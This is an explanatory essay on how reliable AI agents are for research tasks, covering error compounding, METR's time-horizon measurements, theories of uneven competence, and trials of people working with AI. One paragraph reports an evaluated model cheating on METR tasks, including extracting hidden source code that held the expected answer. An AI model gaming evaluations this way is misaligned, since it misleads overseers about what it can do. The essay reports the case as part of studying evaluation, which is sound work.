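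Real agents depart from this formula partly because they can notice and correct their own mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error at 5% of its steps but corrects four out of five before they do damage. Only 1% of its steps then leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing the 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%. The agents in the study by Rabanser and colleagues coped well with injected faults, which shows that they can recover when a tool visibly fails. But a number misread from a table produces no error message, so the agent is more likely to use it in later steps.

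Errors are also not independent when they share a cause. An agent that misunderstands a review's inclusion criteria at the start will make related errors throughout. In the extreme case, 5% of runs begin with a misunderstanding that ruins every step, and the other 95% contain no errors. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but the agent completes the 20-step task 95% of the time, instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent.

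Checking is less effective when agents' errors have shared causes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of items wrong, and a second agent that checks its work overlooks 10% of the errors. If the two fail independently, undetected errors remain in only 1% of items. If they misread the same passages in the same way, the figure could be close to 10%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities is invalid.

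A long process can also go wrong without an obvious failure at any one step. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Measuring the accuracy of each step separately could easily miss this, so it is much safer to estimate a long task's success rate by running the whole task.

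### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has tested agents on whole tasks that take humans from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. This length measures the task's difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

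The current test suite, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and records how long they take, and it estimates the times for the rest. Each model then attempts each task several times. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success p from the task's length t:

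p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p = 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of h. The table gives METR's estimates for four models from the first half of 2026.

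| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 |

The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the estimates are too uncertain to support strong conclusions from this reversal. The 80% horizons have grown from under a minute for GPT-4 in 2023 to about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is further evidence that reliability on tasks of a given length improves with capability.

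If an agent had a constant, independent chance of a fatal error in each minute of work, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every model. All four ratios in the table are larger, probably because length is only part of what makes a task difficult, so agents fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. For example, METR found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

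Researchers will often need much better than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Extending its fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 would give a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while assuming a constant error rate per minute and the same 50% horizon would give about 10 minutes. METR says that measuring this properly would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks or a different method could change the answer considerably.

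Even the published horizons depend a good deal on how they are calculated. METR (2026) recalculated the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the assumed results were strictly better, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. The steeper curve also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the table shows.

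The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The data are weakest for the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest models. According to METR, only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times. METR considers any measured horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current task suite.

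Estimates of what a model can do can also depend on how cheating is scored. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If it counts cheating as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If it discards the runs with cheating, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

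The tasks also differ from most research work because they are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can mostly be scored automatically. The human times come from people new to the project, who probably take longer than someone who already knows it. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the quality of the whole result than when scoring is automatic. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

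A long time horizon doesn't help much in judging whether a system can screen a thousand abstracts. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Screening is likewise a task of about a minute, repeated for each abstract, and the difficulty is keeping the error rate low across all thousand.

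## Why competence is uneven

Researchers have proposed several causes of jaggedness: uneven training text, rewards given only for tasks a computer can grade, limits on what a model can perceive, missing context, and scoring rules that favour guessing. All of them can operate at once, but they would produce different failures, and some are much easier for a user to fix than others.

### What the training text contains

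A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) argued that this should affect everything the model does later. It predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely string of words, even on tasks like decoding a cipher, where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness. Models of the time behaved this way. For example, they were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a likely sequence.

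Reasoning models get a lot of further training, which might have removed the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on messages with every letter shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. o1 decoded 92% of them when the hidden text was very likely and 47% when it was very unlikely. It had much less trouble with rare tasks than earlier models had, but partly because the tasks were easy. It sorted ordinary words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, but when every word began with "i", it did substantially better at alphabetical order, the more common task.

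Outsiders can't see what o1's training data contained, so these tests show only that performance correlates with how common something seems to be. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) controlled frequency directly by adding new tasks to the training text of small language models. Only the larger of these models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

They explain this with a simplified network that can hold a limited number of features and keeps those with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. Suppose one task makes up 85% of the data and another 15%, and in each task the first three features contribute 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The utilities are 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for the common task and 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for the rare one. A network with room for two features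 uses both for the common task, while one with room for three also holds the rare task's main feature. In small networks, training on the common task also overwrites whatever the network learned from one example of the rare task before the next one appears.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 short problems in mainstream programming languages and in five esoteric ones, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in the esoteric languages with any of the prompting methods tested. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python and 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck, an esoteric language with only eight commands. Scarce training data may not be the whole reason for the gap in scores, because esoteric languages are also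 hard by design.

A system can sometimes work around such a gap. In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models work as agents that could run and debug their programs and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4, which had failed almost everything before, solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. In Brainfuck it did this mainly by writing programs in a familiar language to generate the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this method, its score fell from 79 out of 80 problems to 29. The number of examples online did not predict which languages were hardest. All six agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has 16 times as many projects.

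Familiarity doesn't always help, either. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models about the findings of policy studies, and found no sign that accuracy depended on a study's citation count. One case was a famous experiment in which parents arrived late more often after daycare centres began to fine them for it. Models answered correctly only 39% of the time. They did worst on counter-intuitive findings.

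The training-text explanation can be reconciled with this. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how a frequent association can act as a shortcut that outweighs the evidence in the prompt, and the idea that fines discourage people is presumably much more common than the result of one experiment. But the explanation is hard to refute, because someone can find a common pattern to blame after almost any failure.

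Models' tendency to follow familiar patterns matters in research, where the interesting data are often surprising. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on tables whose values contradicted real-world facts. The models could often read a single altered cell correctly, but on harder questions they often justified their answers with real-world facts instead of the table's values. Stronger models coped better with long questions, but still did worse on the altered tables than on the originals.

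### What a computer can grade

After the text-prediction stage, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that this training drives the jagged frontier. A model can practise a task if it can start afresh each time, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and coding meet these conditions, so models improve at them quickly. Strategy, creative work and common-sense problems mostly don't meet them.

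AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's law", from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is most verifiable when people agree on what a good answer is and a computer can check answers within seconds, check many at once, track their quality closely, and rank them instead of only passing or failing them. Some parts of a research project can be much more verifiable than others. For example, past systematic reviews provide an answer key for abstract screening, but there is no such key for whether a review asked a worthwhile question.

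Drawing on interviews with experts, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly reports that models match human experts in some easily checked fields, such as mathematics and coding. It finds that they lag where the effects of a decision take a long time to appear, or where judging the result requires taste.

The most direct evidence comes from *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by about 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task used in the training and fell by about 3.2 points on other kinds. The researchers then trained three copies of one small model, one each on mathematics, code, and knowledge-heavy questions from fields such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics helped with code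 and vice versa, but neither helped with the knowledge-heavy questions. Training on those questions did help with mathematics and code. These models were tiny by current standards, and skills may transfer more widely in larger ones.

It is difficult to measure how far models lag on work that is hard to check. Wei points out that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade are easy to verify, so the field has mostly measured progress where this theory expects it to be fastest. *The Illusion of What If* (2026), a partial exception, put open-ended "what if" questions to six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All six did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. That fits the theory, but the paper instead suggests that cause and effect are more stable in science, which would make the questions easier for anyone.

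Verifiability also can't explain why models miscount mugs. A computer could generate millions of pictures containing a known number of mugs and grade every answer instantly, so by the verifier's law models should be excellent at counting them. Karpathy has since told an audience that users are "slightly at the mercy of" whatever AI companies put into the training mix, according to Dubach in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. This is a plausible explanation, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because companies choose which verifiable skills to train and outsiders mostly can't see those choices.

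### What the model perceives

Some failures arise from how input is converted into numbers, before the model does any reasoning. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token is represented by a code number, so the model has no direct access to its letters. To count the r's in "strawberry", it must have learned how its tokens are spelled. Images are also converted into numbers, which can lose fine detail and exact positions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning helped far less on the visual puzzles than on the symbolic ones, which is the best evidence for an input limit.

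Tokens make spelling tasks harder but not impossible. When McCoy and colleagues asked o1 to form acronyms from the second letter of each word, it was right 99.9% of the time. Some current models do much better than others on the visual puzzles, so the visual weakness isn't a fixed limit either. And an input limit can't explain reasoning errors about text the model has read correctly.

A researcher can easily test for this cause. If a system misinterprets a graph but gets the right answer from the same data in a table, the problem is in reading the graph.

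### What nobody told the model

A new research assistant gradually learns that the team excludes pilot studies, or that one laboratory reports its doses in unusual units. Current models don't retain lessons like these permanently. In *The Shape of AI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick calls this a major source of jaggedness, and AISI lists learning on the job among the main abilities current systems lack. A system can repeat a mistake on the thousandth abstract that somebody corrected on the first, unless the correction goes into its instructions or a stored note.

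Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts a number on what missing information costs. Let X be everything the model sees and Y the output that the user wants. The reliability ceiling is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before seeing the input, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. No model can exceed this ceiling, however large it is.

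Suppose a team screens abstracts and includes half of them. The text is enough to decide 80% of the abstracts. The other 20% depend on an unwritten rule, and from the text alone either decision is equally likely. The ceiling is then 0.8, and the best possible accuracy is 90%, because a guess will be right on half of the unclear abstracts. Writing the rule down raises the ceiling to 1. If the reviewers decide unclear cases by personal taste that they can't put into words, no instruction or larger model will close the gap. Majumdar uses "resolvable gap" for the part that more information could close and "subjective gap" for the rest.

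As evidence, the paper compares the best scores on benchmarks where leading models' scores have converged. These scores are nearly perfect in mathematics, but most are well below the maximum in writing. This evidence is only suggestive, since low writing scores could also reflect inconsistent grading. The theory also doesn't explain failures on complete and unambiguous tasks. The picture of the mugs contains everything needed to count them, so the ceiling is 1, yet models still fall short of it.

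### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that training and testing reward models for guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". When a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns a tenth of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who train or select models by such scores will tend to get models that guess. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

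This cause explains why models state wrong answers as confidently as right ones, but not why they get some things wrong and others right. It makes the other weaknesses more dangerous by hiding them. A system that left a table cell blank whenever it couldn't read a graph would be far easier to work with than one that filled in a plausible number.

### Gans's bridge

Whatever causes the gaps in an AI system's competence, users may run into them more often than an average suggests. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains why in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. His mathematical model places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them by interpolation. Its estimates are good near a known point and worst in the middle of a wide gap between known points.

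Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge, joined by planks that sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends only 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Someone who can safely cross only gaps under 6 metres would see that the average gap is 5 metres, set out, and spend most of the walk in danger. This is an example of the inspection paradox. Wide gaps take up more room, so a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall into one.

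In this picture, scaling up an AI model means adding pylons. Doubling their number by halving every span has the following effect.

| | Original bridge | Twice as many pylons |
|---|---|---|
| Spans | 2 m and 8 m | 1 m and 4 m |
| Average span | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| Average span experienced | 6.8 m | 3.4 m |
| Experienced average divided by plain average | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Share of the walk on spans over 6 m | 80% | 0% |

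Every span is shorter, so reliability improves. The relative unevenness stays the same, because the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones.

The full model scatters the known points at random, with an average of λ points per unit of distance. The average gap is 1/λ, but the average gap a user experiences is 2/λ, twice as long. At a distance d into a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X, which averages X/6 over the gap. The average squared error a user experiences is therefore 2/λ divided by 6, or 1/(3λ). Doubling the density halves this error, but it is still twice the error calculated from the average gap.

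Gans suggests that this constant ratio helps to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. This holds for relative unevenness, but the last row of the table matters more to a user whose needs are fixed. With randomly placed pylons and an average span of 5 metres, 66% of the walk is on spans longer than 6 metres. Doubling the number of pylons reduces this to 31%, and doubling it again reduces it to 5%. Failures on a given kind of work can therefore become rare even if the model remains just as jagged in relative terms.

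These results depend on the assumption of a "rough" landscape, where the right answer varies along the line like Brownian motion, a random path that is jagged at every scale. Even neighbouring tasks can then have very different answers. Gans chose this assumption for mathematical convenience and did not derive it from data on AI systems. Where answers follow a rule, as in arithmetic, an AI system that has learned the rule can be right on tasks far from any example it has seen. In Gans's model, extra knowledge also never worsens performance on any task, but Hu and colleagues found that further training lowered accuracy on some kinds of task.

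The averages of 5 and 6.8 metres differ only in how they weight the spans. A benchmark that weights every span equally gives 5, while a random sample of the user's own tasks gives 6.8, which is the figure the user needs.

### A small network with known gaps

Nobody can list everything a large model should have learned and check which parts are missing. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, did this for small networks with about 40,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, using an artificial game. Each round of the game places four weights in five slots. A high total in slot 1 switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The other four slots don't affect the mode. The mode sets the odds for the next round, which the network has to predict.

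The trained networks had a tiny average error, but on some specially constructed sequences their predictions were as far off as if they had used the wrong mode. A simple classifier could read slot 1's total from a network's internal state on 97–98% of boards, but the totals of the irrelevant slots on only 5–10%. In other runs, most of the boards the networks misread had a slot 1 total close to a cutoff between low, middling and high.

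Besides uneven coverage of the training data, the format of the input caused errors. Tsiokos gave some networks the exact totals, either as plain numbers or with a separate on/off input for each possible value. Three runs with on/off inputs misread 0, 0 and 2 of 24,435 boards, while three with plain numbers misread 317, 121 and 10, although the information and the training data were the same. Later training could also damage a skill. A component that calculated the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases got only 393, 5 and 518 right after a single training step aimed at prediction alone.

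This experiment used one game and three runs per condition, and its results may not carry over to large language models. But it shows that a system can have the right information and still fail because of the form the information takes, or because later training disrupts a skill it once had.

### Will the gaps close?

Optimists expect developers to keep widening what models can learn. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner reports that researchers at AI companies look for new things to scale up besides the size of existing models. They believe they have several at an early stage, including reasoning training, images and other non-text data, and training for agents. Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models pick up rarer tasks also supports this view. Automatic grading can spread to more kinds of work too, because preparing an answer key or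 a good set of tests in advance can make a task much easier to verify, as Wei notes. According to Dubach, Karpathy thinks that everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argues that AI capabilities will probably remain extremely uneven. Mollick thinks the memory problem may prove harder than AI companies expect, and that AI could become superhuman in many areas without ever covering the full range of human tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell goes further in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, writing that the inconsistency arguably comes from intrinsic limits of language models. The essay quotes OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever as saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

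Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between these in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In an earlier conversation published by Asterisk, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could make AI reliable without innovation. The large improvements since then don't show whether he was right, because new models generally combine more computing power with new methods.

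Part of the disagreement is about whether performance on each task or the gap between tasks matters more. As on Gans's bridge, performance can improve everywhere while the relative gaps stay the same or even grow. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* describes a study of thousands of real work tasks that tested whether AI progress comes in sudden "crashing waves" or as a "rising tide". A rising tide would help a researcher who wants one particular task done well, but it wouldn't show that the hardest tasks are catching up, which is what matters to someone hoping to hand over a whole project.

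The main dispute is whether skills learned on gradable tasks spread to tasks that are hard to grade. Hu and colleagues' tests of small models suggest that they spread unevenly. Systems will probably keep getting more reliable at fixed tasks, but it seems premature to expect their performance on hard-to-grade work to catch up on its own.

The most useful test to help settle this would give each new generation of models the same hard-to-verify tasks, such as choosing which of several studies to run, and have experts grade the results blind. Each generation would also do a set of verifiable tasks that take people equally long. The verifiable tasks would need to be hard enough that no model gets close to 100%, because otherwise the gap in scores between the two sets would shrink just because the verifiable scores could not rise much further. If the gap narrowed over several generations without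 special training on the hard-to-verify tasks, that would be strong evidence for the optimists. AISI suggests a simpler sign of progress, which is AI winning competitions that need human judges, such as essay prizes.

Another approach is to train a model on one skill and see which others improve. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) presents a theory in which unevenness comes from how training divides optimization effort among skills. The theory predicts that scaling up a narrow objective won't necessarily make a model's abilities more even, but that adding an objective for a neglected skill can revive it. Suppose a developer adds automatic grading for graph reading to a model's training. If only graph reading improves, companies will have to close the gaps one at a time, and those in unusual research tasks may remain for a long time.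 If map reading and the interpretation of microscope images also improve, the gaps could close much faster.

The role of missing context is the easiest to test. Researchers could give a system the same task twice, first with a short request and then with everything an experienced colleague would know, and see which failures remain. To test learning on the job, they could check whether a system that receives corrections every week makes fewer mistakes in its twentieth week than in its first, including on cases the corrections didn't cover.

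## How well people judge where AI can be trusted

While these gaps last, users have to judge for themselves which work to give an AI system. Most try the system on a few tasks and infer what else it can probably do. Trials that compare people's results with and without AI show that these judgements can be badly wrong, even when professionals are working in their own field.

### The consultants' experiment

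The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from one of these trials. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *Organization Science* published the final version in 2026, but the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief overview of how to write good prompts.

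About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well from simple prompts, so they described the work as inside the frontier.

The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers and BCG designed this case to lie outside the frontier. The spreadsheet of financial data looked complete, but the accompanying interview notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 got the case wrong when given the instructions, data and interviews together.

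| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: time to reach the last one | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brand case: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

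On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster on average. Quality rose by 30% with GPT-4 alone and 34% with the overview. The graders were business students who didn't know which answers came from AI users. Footwear design specialists who regraded the work found even larger gains, so the students probably weren't just responding to fluent writing.

Weaker consultants seemed to gain the most from AI. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), AI users in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without AI.

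On the brand case, AI made the consultants faster but less accurate. The control group's results show that consultants were capable of solving it. Harvard Business School attributes the errors to over-reliance on the AI's analysis, and the shorter working times fit that explanation. As a rough estimate, if GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, and each consultant either accepted its answer or did as well as the control group, then about 16% of the consultants with GPT-4 alone would have accepted the wrong answer, and about 29% of those who also had the overview.

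Their mistakes were also hard to spot from the writing. Separate graders, who did not know the right answer, scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Wrong recommendations written without AI scored 5.3 on average, and using AI raised that score by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, to around 7. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged 6.0. A manager who judged by persuasiveness would often have preferred a wrong recommendation written with AI to a correct one written without it.

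The 2023 results are a poor guide to what AI can do now, since a current model might well solve the brand case. That case was also the only one used to represent work outside the frontier, and the researchers picked it because GPT-4 failed it, so the drop of 19 percentage points does not show how often AI misleads consultants in their ordinary work. The experiment did not test GPT-4 alone, so it measured how well people did with the model, not how reliable the model was.

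The design is still useful because anyone with a task that has a known answer can give AI to a random half of the people doing it and compare how often each half is right. A benchmark can't replace this comparison, because a system that is right 70% of the time could make people more or less accurate, depending on whether they catch its errors.

### Generalising from one answer to the next

The consultants who worked on the brand case had not done the shoe tasks, so the experiment can't show whether success at one kind of work makes people expect success at another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this question directly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They use the term "human generalization function" for how people who see a model answer one question form a belief about whether it will answer another.

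In their online survey, participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, had little effect on how well they expected it to do arithmetic. People reacted more to failures than to successes. A statistical model trained on the responses predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour did little to change expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change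 them.

This is sensible reasoning about a person, since somebody who fails an easy question will probably fail a harder one. With AI, it can mislead in both directions. A user who sees a model miscount mugs may wrongly conclude that it can't do algebra, and a model that answers one question correctly may fail a nearly identical one. Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then failed another puzzle with almost the same wording. Current models are still inconsistent in this way on some puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam*.

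Vafa and colleagues show that a stronger model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model sees that it can only do arithmetic and gives it nothing else. When the same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, they assume it can do all mathematics and give it every kind of problem, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

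If there are 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

| | Questions given to the model | Right | Wrong | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Stronger model | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

The stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can, and more, but it is less accurate in use. If each right answer adds 1 to the value the user gets and each wrong answer subtracts c, the weaker model is worth 100 and the stronger one 200 − 100c. The user is therefore worse off with the stronger model if c is above 1, that is, if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

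In general, a model's accuracy in use is

Σ h(x|f) × t(x)

where t(x) is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x|f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. An ordinary benchmark uses the same mix of questions for every model, so a model that can answer everything a rival can, and more, never scores lower. But people choose the mix after seeing what the model can do. Vafa and colleagues prove that, for any such pair of models, some pattern of human choices would make the weaker one more accurate in use, unless one of the models gets everything right or everything wrong.

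Their evidence that this happens with real models is less convincing. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the questions each could answer. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57 out of 1, when right and wrong answers mattered equally. When a wrong answer mattered 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last. But those scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from a sample of 500 question pairs, so the order could be partly due to chance.

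With such a heavy penalty for mistakes, each of the eight scores depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people would give the model roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions, and this was true of the weakest models as well as GPT-4. However, the survey didn't name any models, and participants saw only one answer before revising their estimate. Regular users see many more answers and might learn to judge better.

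### METR's developer trials

Experienced people can also misjudge what AI does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 software developers. They worked on large, established open-source projects (ones whose code is public) that they had contributed to for five years on average.

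The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They didn't have to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

On average, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time a task took by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had saved 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

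The 19% figure is based on the time developers reported spending on each task. They may therefore have known roughly how long each task took and still misjudged AI's effect, because that effect depends on how long the same task would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe for a single task. The trial could estimate the effect only because it randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI.

The recorded time also partly reflects reliability, because it included any changes a reviewer asked for. The projects had high standards, and another developer typically reviewed each piece of work before it was accepted. A system that quickly produced faulty code would therefore lose much of its speed advantage.

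Becker and colleagues caution against applying the slowdown to other settings or later models. The sample was small, the developers knew their projects extremely well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. But the developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed were off by about 40 percentage points, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on users' impressions.

In August 2025, METR began a larger follow-up with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

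These estimates are hard to interpret because AI had become so useful that many developers didn't want to work without it, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it reduces the total by 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the study will find a reduction of only 7%.

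METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup are probably too low.

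The original trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. Leaving out those tasks could have made AI look less helpful than it was, but it doesn't easily explain why the developers were wrong about the tasks they did submit.

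METR is considering several other study designs, but each has drawbacks. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each person to use AI for all their tasks or none would also reduce this selection, but even more people might refuse to join. As AI becomes more useful, a fair comparison group will probably be harder to find.

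### What surveys can add

Surveys don't need a comparison group, so they are cheap and can cover far more people. Their results tend to be more favourable to AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of scientists with data on how people use Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists said they used some form of AI every day, and they reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Most of the study's researchers work at Google, which sells AI.

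THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that the survey covered 637 scientists in the US and UK. The seven-hour average is for those who reported a net saving, so the average for everyone surveyed is presumably lower. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users.

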